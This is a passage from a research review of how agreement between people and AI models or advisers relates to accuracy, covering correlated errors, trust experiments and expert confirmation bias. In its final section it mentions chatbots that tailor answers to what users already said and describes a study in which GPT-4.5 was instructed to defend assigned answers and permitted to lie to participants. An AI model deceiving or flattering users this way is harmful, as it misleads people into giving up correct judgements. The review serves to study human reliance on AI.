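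If every question had only two answers, the committee and Sonnet would have agreed on 72% of them, which is 6.5 points above Sonnet's accuracy. Some questions had more than two answers, and on those, agreement overstates accuracy only if the two often chose the same wrong answer. For agreement to overstate accuracy across the whole set, they would have to choose the same wrong answer on about 70% of the questions both got wrong.

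Help from a model can increase the overlap between people's errors and the model's. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees' accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 37% to 21%. People who consult a model before deciding will agree with it more often, and some of that agreement comes from adopting its errors.

People and language models also seem to make mistakes on the same everyday reasoning questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports this overlap between people and 46 open-weight models, and finds that small changes of wording affected both alike. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the forecasting errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking a model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation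 but did not reliably remove it.

Agreement can also underestimate a model's accuracy. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a 2026 pilot study of 30 mammograms, the AI did poorly on seven cases and most radiologists were wrong on six. Only one case was in both groups, compared with about 1.4 expected if the errors were independent. If the AI's seven poor results are counted as errors, it was right on 77% of cases but would have agreed with the majority of radiologists on only 63%, so anyone judging it by agreement would have underrated it.

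In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts missed, so it can't have repeated many of those mistakes. The strongest models may now be good enough at some tasks that agreement with people understates their accuracy, even though they tend to do worse on the cases people find hard.

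### Errors that models share with one another

A second model is often a poor check on the first because the two often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

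Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models by the consensus strategy, marking an answer right whenever it matched their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The gap formula allows for both mistakes, because a weaker model has more errors to share with the judge, and a stronger one is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

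Models can share many of their errors on specialised questions. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models' confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared mistakes either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a group of Claude models were typically confident when they were wrong together, though the sample was only 46 questions.

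Models still share fewer errors with people than with each other. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between a person and a model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A human colleague is therefore probably a better check on a model than a second model of similar accuracy.

### What agreement can't separate

A high agreement rate may mean that the model is accurate or that it makes the same mistakes as the person, and she can't tell which from the rate alone. Byun and Wilder study this problem in a formal model. Their decision-maker can compare any number of the AI's predictions with her own, but rarely sees outcomes. She knows how closely the two sets of predictions correlate, but not how closely the AI's predictions correlate with the outcomes.

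If a person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can be sure of doing better with the AI than without it as long as she believes its predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, that minimum is higher. The more error she and the AI might share, the better the AI must be, or the worse her own predictions, before a cautious person can safely use it.

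People may not try to allow for the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's answer as new evidence when it largely repeats what she already knows. With enough overlap, an AI can leave such a person worse off than she would be alone. The paper leaves open whether people learn to allow for overlap as they use an AI repeatedly.

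### When advisers' errors are independent

Pescetelli and Yeung (preprint 2018, journal version 2021) ran three experiments on these two situations, first with independent errors and then with dependent ones. All three used the dot-comparison task and held everyone's accuracy at about 71%. Half the participants heard the error tone.

The first experiment had 46 participants and four advisers. Two advisers were 80% accurate and two were 60% accurate, and one adviser in each pair was calibrated. The calibrated advisers were always right when they said they were sure. The others were equally likely to be right whether they said they were sure or unsure. All four said they were sure half the time, so participants couldn't do well just by trusting the most confident adviser.

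Without feedback, participants can judge an adviser's calibration only by how often they agree with it. A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with 70% of a calibrated adviser's confident answers. She will agree with 54% of its unsure answers if the adviser is accurate and 38% if it is inaccurate. With an uncalibrated adviser, she will agree equally often whether it sounds confident or unsure.

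Participants gave accurate and calibrated advisers higher trust ratings and were influenced more by them. Feedback had no detectable effect on either pattern. Within the no-feedback group alone, both differences in influence were significant, but the differences in trust ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for calibration). With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. It does show that people can learn something about advisers without seeing outcomes, as they should be able to when errors are independent.

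### Accuracy against agreement

In their second experiment, with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. They expected participants to be right on seven of every ten cases with an adviser. They set how often each adviser agreed with participants who were right and with participants who were wrong. The last column gives the kappa that these settings imply.

| Adviser | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Kappa |
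|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% | 0.47 |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% | −0.05 |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% | 0.13 |

The gap formula reproduces the table. For each of the two advisers who repeat half of the participant's errors, the agreement rate equals the accuracy. The inaccurate adviser who often agrees repeats five-sixths of the errors, so the agreement rate is 0.3 × (2 × 5/6 − 1), or 20 points, above the adviser's accuracy. The accurate adviser who agrees less repeats one-sixth, so the agreement rate is 20 points below accuracy. This adviser's errors are close to independent of the participant's, so someone who is right 70% of the time would see roughly the same pattern with an ordinary good adviser.

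Agreement from the inaccurate adviser who often agrees should make the participant a little less confident. She is right in 5.5 of the 8 cases where they agree, or 69%, which is slightly below her usual 70%, and in 1.5 of the 2 cases where they disagree, or 75%.

Without feedback, agreement strongly raised trust ratings (p < 0.001), and accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but agreement still raised trust (p = 0.02).

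The results for influence were more mixed. Without feedback, people moved further towards advisers who often agreed with them (p = 0.007) and towards accurate ones (p = 0.05). The paper treats the borderline accuracy effect as significant, although it treats an almost identical result for calibration in the first experiment as not significant.

Pescetelli and Yeung attribute the accuracy effect to confidence. People tend to be surer when they are right, so an accurate adviser agrees more with the answers they are sure of. Suppose a participant is on average 80% sure when she is right and 65% sure when she is wrong, and weights the credit she gives advisers by her confidence. The accurate adviser who often agrees would then average 68%, the inaccurate one who often agrees 65%, the accurate one who agrees less 59%, and the inaccurate one who agrees less 56%. Accuracy raises an adviser's credit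 at each level of agreement, but the inaccurate adviser who often agrees, and is right 60% of the time, still ranks above the accurate one who agrees less, and is right 80% of the time.

The way Pescetelli and Yeung measured influence in their second experiment may also have contributed. An accurate adviser disagrees mostly when the participant is wrong, and therefore less sure. People change their minds more readily when they are unsure, so participants could have moved further towards the advice after an accurate adviser's disagreements even if they trusted all four advisers equally. The researchers recognised this problem in their third experiment and compared influence only on cases of medium confidence, but they had not done so in the second.

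### Agreeing with confident answers

The third experiment tested the confidence explanation directly, with 48 people after exclusions. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time, as independent advisers would. They differed only in which of a participant's correct answers they agreed with. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of the confident ones and 60% of the unsure ones, the "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and the "unbiased" adviser agreed with 70% of both.

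All three advisers would score the same on a count of agreements or correct answers. Without feedback, people trusted the bias-sharing adviser most, and clearly more than the unbiased one. The difference from the anti-bias adviser was less clear (p = 0.07, one-sided test). With feedback, people trusted the anti-bias adviser most and the bias-sharing one least, although the tone indicated that they were equally accurate.

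That reversal makes sense if people value useful advice as well as correct advice, because support is more useful when a person is unsure of a correct answer than when she already feels certain. The results without feedback only partly fit the confidence explanation. A simulated judge that weighted agreement by confidence clearly preferred the bias-sharing adviser to the anti-bias one. People instead clearly preferred the bias-sharing adviser to the unbiased one, and they trusted the unbiased adviser slightly less than the anti-bias one.

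### Choosing whom to ask

People often choose their sources of advice, and what they have learned about a source can affect whether they consult it again. Jaquiery and Yeung studied such choices in 2024 in nine experiments, with 360 people after exclusions. Three of the experiments, described earlier, compared more and less accurate advisers, and the other six involved agreement.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
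|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who agrees more, rather than one who agrees less | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate adviser, rather than one who agrees more | 54% | 49% | 83% |

In the first row, the two advisers had similar accuracy. Without feedback, people preferred the one who agreed more often, and with feedback they had no clear preference. But the difference between the two groups who judged dates could have been due to chance.

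The dots experiment, in the second row, compared an adviser who was right 80% of the time with one who agreed with 80% of the participant's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Participants were right 71% of the time, so the gap formula gives the agreeing adviser an accuracy of 63%, 17 points below the agreement rate. In the dates experiments, which used a timeline, one adviser was typically about 4 years from the true date and 16 from the participant's estimate, and these distances were swapped for the other adviser.

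People chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time when they received feedback, the clearest preference in any of the nine experiments. Without feedback, they chose each adviser about half the time on average, though some participants always chose the accurate one, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest were spread in between.

The even split doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, because that would have heavily favoured the agreeing adviser. The advantage would be smaller if people weighted agreement by their own confidence. In the dots experiment, the two advisers behaved alike whenever the participant was right and differed only when she was wrong, which is when she tended to be less sure. If she was 65% sure on average in those cases, the agreeing adviser would earn only about 5 points more credit. Jaquiery and Yeung also suggest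 that people may grow suspicious of an adviser who agrees with their guesses.

They also consider that opposite preferences may have cancelled each other out, or that people with no basis for choosing picked a favourite arbitrarily. In the other dots experiments, most people's choices stayed near an even split, so the strong preferences here look real. Each person took part only once, so nobody knows whether someone who prefers agreement in one task would also prefer it in another.

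In the dots experiment, the accurate adviser raised participants' accuracy by about 5 points while they were getting to know the advisers, and the agreeing adviser lowered it by about 1 point. Without feedback, many participants didn't act on this difference when they later chose between the advisers.

### Why agreement counted even with feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung found in their second experiment that agreement raised trust even among people who heard the error tone. They suggest that this is due to confirmation bias, meaning that people give more weight to an adviser's agreement than to disagreement.

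Whether this works depends on what the extra weight applies to. Suppose a participant scores each adviser correctly from the feedback but counts every agreement twice. The accurate adviser who often agrees then scores 81%, and the accurate one who agrees less scores 84%. The double counting favours the wrong adviser, because the one who agrees less is right in 5.5 of 6 agreements, while the other is right in only 6.5 of 8.

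The effect does appear in another version, where she gives an adviser only half credit for being right when she was wrong. The accurate advisers then score 72.5% and 67.5%, and the inaccurate ones 57.5% and 52.5%. In each pair, the adviser who agrees more often scores 5 points higher, while accuracy adds 15 points. This fits the finding that accuracy had the larger effect on trust. If this version is right, the effect comes more from people resenting or forgetting corrections than from overvaluing support.

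A simpler possibility is that people didn't fully work out what the tone meant. If the participant and the model agreed and neither answer changed, the tone meant that both were wrong. If they disagreed, the participant had to remember whether she had switched answers to tell which of them had been right. Anyone who sometimes skipped that step would be left with agreement as a guide.

Jaquiery and Yeung's dates experiment with feedback helps separate these ideas. Participants saw the correct answer, so they had nothing to work out, and they chose the adviser who agreed more only 52% of the time. A general preference for agreement should have appeared there too. The evidence is weak, though, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 62%, each participant had only 15 cases with each adviser, and the adviser who agreed more was slightly less accurate (67% against 71%), which may have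 offset a small preference for agreement.

### From one judge to a group

When people learn from each other, shared errors can reinforce themselves. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated groups of agents who repeatedly judged whether the answer was A or B, saw another agent's opinion, and updated their trust in that agent by the error-correction rule with a step of 0.1. A and B were correct equally often. Half the agents initially leaned towards A and half towards B, and the two halves were equally accurate on average.

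When agents always learned the outcome, they came to trust both halves equally. Without outcomes, they used confidence-weighted agreement and trusted agents who shared their leaning more than those who didn't. This gap in trust was widest when the evidence on each question was weak, because agents then relied more on their leanings. Adding random error to agents' perception narrowed the gap, but only because they came to trust everyone less.

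In another set of 1,000-round simulations, the agents began revising their leanings based on experience halfway through. If they met partners at random and gave every opinion full weight, both halves of the group moved towards the correct view that A and B were equally common, even without feedback. If they chose partners they trusted, their leanings could persist even when they learned the outcome in 80% of rounds. When they learned it in fewer than 40% of rounds, the two halves could drift to opposite extremes, one believing that the answer was almost always A and the other almost always B.

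The simulated agents all learned by the same rule, and none came to distrust an adviser who agreed too readily. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants varied far more. Without feedback, some consistently chose the accurate adviser over the agreeing one, so real groups may divide less sharply than the simulated ones.

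## Reliance on prediction models that agree or disagree with their users

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers were recorded voices giving opinions about dots. People might judge a prediction model differently, since many already have strong views about how good computers are. Lu and Yin tested this in three experiments published in 2021. When people learned nothing about the model's accuracy, they relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often, although it was no more accurate. A similar experiment a year later found hardly any such effect.

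### Changing agreement without changing accuracy

Participants recruited on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk completed 30 cases of the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used. They answered each case before and after seeing the model's yes-or-no prediction. On the first 20 cases, the models agreed with participants to different degrees. On the last ten, everyone saw the same cases and predictions, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first phase.

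To control agreement, the researchers needed to know in advance what most people would answer. They ran a pilot in which 315 people judged samples of cases from a pool of 214 and rated their confidence. For the first phase, they chose 20 cases about which people had felt confident and on which at least 80% had given the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these and wrong on six. For the second phase, they chose ten of the cases that people had felt least sure about, where a model had the best chance of influencing them.

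The high-agreement model copied the majority on all 20 cases and, like the majority, was right on 14. Lu and Yin made the other two models by flipping its predictions in pairs. Each pair contained one prediction that the majority got right and one that it got wrong, so flipping both lowered agreement by two cases and left accuracy unchanged. Each pair also contained one "yes" and one "no", so all three models predicted "yes" 14 times. Flipping three pairs produced the medium-agreement model, and flipping six produced the low-agreement one.

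| Model | Cases where it matches the majority | Majority errors it repeats | Accuracy | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 of 6 | 70% | −30 points |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3 of 6 | 70% | 0 |
| High agreement | 20 of 20 (100%) | 6 of 6 | 70% | +30 points |

Someone who always sided with the majority and treated agreement as accuracy would think the models were right 40%, 70% and 100% of the time. The last column gives the gap formula's result for a person who is right 70% of the time. Participants sometimes disagreed with the majority, so on average they agreed with the models 45%, 67% and 90% of the time. Judged by those rates, the low-agreement model would seem 25 percentage points less accurate than it was, and the high-agreement model 20 points more accurate.

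Each model was exactly as accurate as the majority, so it was right in half of the cases where they disagreed. Switching to the model's answer in those cases would have helped as often as it hurt.

### More agreement, more reliance

The 301 participants in the first experiment never learned whether any answer was right. In the second phase, people who had used the high-agreement model relied on it more than people who had used the low-agreement model relied on theirs. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations for the agreement fraction (p = 0.037) and 0.49 for the switch fraction (p = 0.004). These effects are moderate. With a gap of 0.49, a random person from the high-agreement group would have a higher switch fraction than a random person from the low-agreement group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The medium-agreement group fell in between and did not differ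 reliably from either.

Earlier agreement made people rely more on the model, both when its predictions were right and when they were wrong. The agreement did not help them tell good predictions from bad ones.

People who had seen more agreement also guessed that the model was more accurate, and rated it as more competent, more reliable and easier to understand. The last rating is odd, because people saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions. It suggests that agreement gave them a good general impression of the model, as well as a higher estimate of its accuracy.

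Lu and Yin describe this as an effect of agreement on cases people feel confident about. But the first phase included only such cases, so the experiment can't show whether confidence made a difference.

### After people learn the model's accuracy

In the second experiment, 466 new participants worked through the same 30 cases, but after the first 20, a screen showed them how often the model had been right. Lu and Yin built four models, again by choosing which majority answers each one matched.

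| Accuracy shown on the screen | Agreement with the majority | Majority errors repeated | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 of 6 | −30 points |
| 50% | 80% | 6 of 6 | +30 points |
| 50% | 50% | 3 of 6 | 0 |

Accuracy now had the main effect. People relied more on the models with 80% accuracy than on those with 50%, by 0.39 standard deviations for the agreement fraction and 0.32 for the switch fraction (p < 0.001 for both). Earlier agreement had no significant effect overall, contrary to Lu and Yin's hypothesis that it would still matter.

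Agreement and accuracy interacted in their effect on the switch fraction (p = 0.029). When the screen showed 50% accuracy, earlier agreement made little difference. When it showed 80%, people tended to rely less on the model that had agreed with them more, though that difference alone could have been chance (p = 0.166). They still rated that model as more competent and reliable.

Lu and Yin suggest that self-doubt explains this. A participant who keeps disagreeing with a model and then learns that it was mostly right may conclude that she is bad at the task. She has some reason to think so. Suppose the model was right on 16 of 20 cases and agreed with her on ten. They disagreed on the other ten, and the model made only four errors, so she was right on at most four of those ten. Her score was therefore at most 14, lower than the model's. If the model had agreed with her on 16 cases, her score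 could be anything from 12 to 20, and she may have done better than the model. If the model got only ten right, she couldn't tell from either level of agreement which of them did better.

A careful participant should therefore rely more on the 80% model that disagreed with her. Whether participants reasoned this way is unknown, because Lu and Yin did not ask them to estimate their own accuracy in this experiment. He and colleagues also link people's views of their own ability to their reliance on AI, arguing that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on it as much as they should.

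The experiment may also have been too small to detect a lasting effect of agreement. Its models differed in agreement by 30 points, half the range in the first experiment. If the effect were also half as large, a sample of 466 people would have had only a 45% to 75% chance of detecting it. But the trend among people who saw the 80% models was in the opposite direction, which makes an undetected positive effect less likely.

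### Confident and unconfident disagreement

The third experiment varied how sure people felt about the cases on which the model agreed or disagreed with them. In the first phase, the model matched the majority on eight of 12 cases and opposed it on four. Six of the agreements were on cases people felt sure about in some groups and unsure about in others, and the four disagreements varied in the same way. The other two agreements were the same for everyone. All four models were right on ten of the 12 cases, and nobody received feedback.

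Lu and Yin expected people to rely more on a model that agreed with their confident answers and less on one that disagreed with them, as the confidence-weighted strategy implies. Their results supported neither hypothesis.

The effect of people's confidence when they disagreed with the model depended on their confidence when they agreed with it. Among people who mostly agreed with the model on cases they were confident about, those who were also confident when they disagreed relied on it less than those who were unsure when they disagreed (p = 0.005 for the agreement fraction and 0.002 for the switch fraction). Among people who mostly agreed with the model on cases they were unsure about, confidence during disagreements made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel unable to do a task well may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

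This result is weaker than its p-values suggest. The groups were meant to agree with the model equally often, but their averages ran from 6.6 to 8.3 of the 12 cases. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight cases. That probably removed the most people from the group with the highest average, and those left in it were the people who departed most from majority opinion. Dropping people for what they did after random assignment can create differences between groups that the treatment did not cause. The reported effect sizes, 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations, are also too small for such low p-values with about 77 people per group.

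This time, Lu and Yin asked people to estimate their own accuracy as well as the model's. People whose agreements with the model fell on cases they were unsure about rated both the model and themselves as less accurate. The gap between the two estimates followed the same pattern as reliance. So agreement seems to change people's opinions of themselves as well as of the model, and how much they follow the model seems to depend on which of the two they rate higher.

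### Predicting re-arrest

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) expected to find the same heuristic in a different task. Homophily is the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself, and here it meant favouring a model that gave the same answers as the participant. Participants read descriptions of real defendants from Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be re-arrested within three years.

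The researchers trained two models of different types, both right about 66% of the time. The first phase had 15 cases. On the ten hard ones, the two models gave opposite predictions, so after a participant answered, the program could show her a prediction that either agreed or disagreed with her. The prediction she saw matched her answer on one, five or nine of the ten, depending on her group. The other five cases were easy, and participants mostly agreed with the models on them, so overall agreement in the three groups was about 33%, 60% and 87%. This range is nearly as wide as in Lu and Yin's first experiment.

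Half the participants learned the true outcome after each case in the first phase. In the second phase, everyone judged another 15 cases using the same model and received no feedback. The researchers also varied the payment for correct predictions of re-arrest and of no re-arrest, but this had no detectable effect. They recruited 862 people and excluded 369 who failed strict attention checks, leaving 493.

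Earlier agreement had practically no effect on the agreement fraction. Without feedback, the switch fraction was 9 points higher after medium agreement than after low agreement, though this could have been chance (p < 0.07, one-sided), and it was no higher after high agreement than after medium. On hard cases alone, the rise from low to medium agreement was statistically significant on all the measures of reliance, again only without feedback. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the model that nearly always agreed with them because it seemed redundant, and the one that nearly always disagreed because it seemed to make many mistakes.

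Without feedback, agreement with the model made participants more confident in their own predictive ability. They rated it 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after medium agreement than after low agreement (p < 0.01), and perhaps another 0.17 points higher after high agreement. With feedback, agreement had no such effect.

Feedback also lowered reliance. In the low-agreement group, for instance, the agreement fraction was 0.66 with feedback and 0.76 without. This may be because feedback showed participants that the model was right only about half the time on the hard cases, which made up two-thirds of the total. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, and on each of these cases one of the two models was right and the other wrong. A model that agreed with a participant on nine of ten hard cases would therefore have been right on about 4.6 of them, and a model that agreed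 on only one would have been right on about 5.4.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results seem to conflict less when people have feedback. Agreement had no clear effect on reliance with either Lu and Yin's summary feedback or Fogliato and colleagues' outcome feedback. Without feedback, one study found a moderate effect and the other a faint one, and the designs differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

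The most important difference between the studies is probably the kind of case on which the model agreed. Lu and Yin used cases people felt sure about, and Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement only on hard ones. The table continues the earlier example of a person who thinks a model is right 70% of the time, and also shows how the model's answer changes the chance that her own answer is right.

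| Case | Her answer, before | After agreement | After disagreement | Model's answer, before | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 95% | 79% | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| Hard | 60% | 78% | 39% | 70% | 78% | 61% |

When the user is confident about a case, agreement adds 25 points to the model's chance of being right and only 5 to hers. On a hard case, it adds 8 points to the model's chance and 18 to hers, so agreement on hard cases is mostly evidence of her own accuracy. This fits both studies. Lu and Yin's participants came to think better of the model and relied on it more, while Fogliato and colleagues' participants came to think better of themselves and relied on the model about as much as before. Lu and Yin's third experiment doesn't test this explanation because it held the amount of agreement roughly constant.

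The way the models presented their advice may have added to this. Lu and Yin's participants saw only a yes or no, so each disagreement directly contradicted them. Fogliato and colleagues' participants also saw the estimated probability of re-arrest. When two similar models disagree on a case, both estimates are usually near 50%, and a person who leans towards "no re-arrest" has little reason to feel contradicted by an estimate of 55%.

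Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone that the model was calibrated and explained what this meant. That gave people evidence of the model's quality before they saw any predictions, so they had less need to judge it by agreement. Lu and Yin's second experiment makes this plausible, because a single accuracy figure removed the clear effect of agreement there. But a statement that a model is calibrated is vaguer than a score of 80%, so its effect was probably weaker.

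Fogliato and colleagues had 18 groups of about 27 people, covering three levels of agreement, three payment schemes and two feedback conditions. Payment made no difference, so the payment schemes can be combined into groups of about 82, compared with about 100 in Lu and Yin's first experiment. Groups of 82 gave them roughly a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34 standard deviations and nearly a 90% chance of detecting one of 0.49. Sample size could therefore explain why they missed the smaller effect, but probably not the larger one.

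They also measured reliance using eight hard and seven easy cases. People and the model usually agree on easy cases, whatever happened earlier, so including them dilutes any effect on the agreement fraction. This dilution can't be the whole explanation, because their analysis of hard cases alone still showed no gain from high agreement. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

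### Models that make human-like errors

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran the closest later test with prediction models. They gave participants much better evidence of accuracy and still found that agreement mattered. First, 305 people answered 50 questions in one of three tasks: predicting the outcome of speed dates, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, or judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21. The researchers then built equally accurate models that erred on the questions most people got wrong ("human-like" errors), on the questions most people got right, or at random.

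Another 596 people each used one model for 50 cases. In the first 25, they learned after every case whether they and the model had been right. At the end of each half, they estimated the model's accuracy before the researchers told them its actual score for that half.

| Model's errors | Agreement with people's first answers | Average perceived accuracy | Opposing advice taken |
|---|---|---|---|
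| Where people err | 74% | 74% | 43% |
| Random | 56% | 72% | 31% |
| Where people are right | 43% | 68% | 26% |

The models' true accuracy averaged about 75%. Someone judging by agreement alone would have rated the first and third models 31 points apart in accuracy, but participants rated them 6 points apart. Outcome feedback therefore corrected most, but not all, of the distortion.

Agreement had no clear effect when Lu and Yin gave people summary feedback, but it did have one when people received fuller, case-by-case feedback. This may be because case-by-case feedback shows people when a model gets something wrong that almost everyone finds obvious, and such errors may lower their opinion of the model more than other errors do. The researchers connect this with Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that people can accept a machine that makes human mistakes, but not one that makes absurd ones.

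The figures for opposing advice probably overstate the difference in trust, as in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, because people change their minds more readily when they are unsure. A model with human-like errors tends to disagree with a person when her answer is unusual, while a model that errs where people are right contradicts her on cases that seem obvious to her. Lu and Yin avoided this problem by giving everyone the same predictions in the second phase.

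The study's regression results suggest that when the model was right and the participant was wrong, participants switched to the model's answer about 47% of the time if its errors were human-like and 36% of the time if it erred where people are right. When the model was wrong and the participant was right, they switched 34% and 12% of the time, respectively. Participants were less likely to switch when they disagreed with the less human-like model, but it disagreed with them so much more often that it changed more answers overall, and their final accuracy was slightly higher with it (p < 0.05).

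Results on other kinds of similarity are mixed. *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* reports a field experiment in which people accepted more advice from a decision support system (DSS) built to behave like them. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration*, people chose repeatedly between trying new options and sticking with ones that had worked well. Similarity to their own choices did not make them more willing to follow an algorithm's recommendations, but consistency over time did.

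People may take agreement as a sign that advice is good, even when the agreement isn't with their own judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on more than one type of input and showed participants whether the inputs pointed to the same answer. Participants followed the advice more when the inputs agreed, although it was right 75% of the time in both cases.

### Advice that confirms a professional's first judgement

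Lu and Yin warned against applying their results to experts because they had tested only crowdworkers on one task. Several studies have since given professionals advice that matched or contradicted what the professionals already thought. Most of these studies measured how much the professionals trusted that advice, not whether past agreement with a model makes people rely on it later.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers where to intercept suspects after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. Interviews with other officers had established which location fitted professional intuition. Officers' trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale when it fitted this intuition and about 4.9 when it didn't (p = 0.003). Explaining the recommendation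 made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when they matched the psychologists' own judgement.

Both papers call this preference for matching advice confirmation bias, but by Bayes' rule, matching advice is more likely to be right when the expert is usually right. If a police officer is 80% sure of a location and thinks the system is right 70% of the time, a recommendation that matches hers has a 90% chance of being right, and one that doesn't has a 37% chance. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to show that officers favour matching advice by more than this, which a gap of 0.4 on a seven-point scale doesn't show.

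Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tried to isolate when matching advice does harm. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. When the AI's estimate was close to a participant's earlier one and both were wrong in the same direction, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 and their own 0.25 in their final answer. When the two estimates were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

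Those weights are weaker evidence than they appear that experts listen more to a model that shares their mistake, because the researchers counted a case as shared error only if the *final* estimate was also wrong in the same direction. This excluded cases in which someone saw matching advice and still moved to a better answer. The researchers did not apply the same filter when the advice was far from the participant's estimate. It is also hard to tell statistically whether a person followed the advice or their own estimate when the two are close together. For half the cases, the same participants had only ten seconds per image. This time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall but weakened the link between matching advice and reliance.

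Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke of doctors who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Keeping an answer that a second opinion supports is normally sensible, but it did harm here because the AI often repeated the doctors' errors, and they couldn't see how often. In *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, its guidance on clinical reasoning and decision-making with AI, Health Education England warns clinicians against uncritically accepting AI output that fits their intuition and against rejecting output that doesn't without due consideration.

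Recent work suggests that people still often reject AI answers that contradict their own. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI correctly contradicted people's first judgement in 21% of all cases, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of those. They tended to stay with their first judgement whether the AI was right or wrong.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, observed something similar in actual work, using verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether a family needed government intervention. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own decision, they rarely changed the decision. They attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on historical data and particular risk factors, or to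 its lack of information about the family's circumstances. Some of those objections may well have been correct, but a caseworker who attributes every disagreement to a flaw in the algorithm won't learn from the disagreements in which the score was right.

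## Conversational assistants with and without feedback

A chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask for the reasons behind it, which a caseworker can't do with a program that only gives a risk score. The chatbot will explain its answer at length, and its reasons give the user new evidence about its accuracy, because she can sometimes spot a bad argument without knowing the right answer. But plausible reasons can also persuade her to give up a correct answer. A chatbot can sound sure when it is wrong, and it can fit its answer to what she has already told it, so its agreement may only repeat her own opinion.

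### Four conversations and a final question

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn a chatbot's accuracy by talking to it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

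The researchers told the model which answer to defend in each conversation and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, its assigned answer was always right for one group, right half the time for another, and never right for a third. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the participant's first answer, so the share of participants it persuaded is a switch fraction. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

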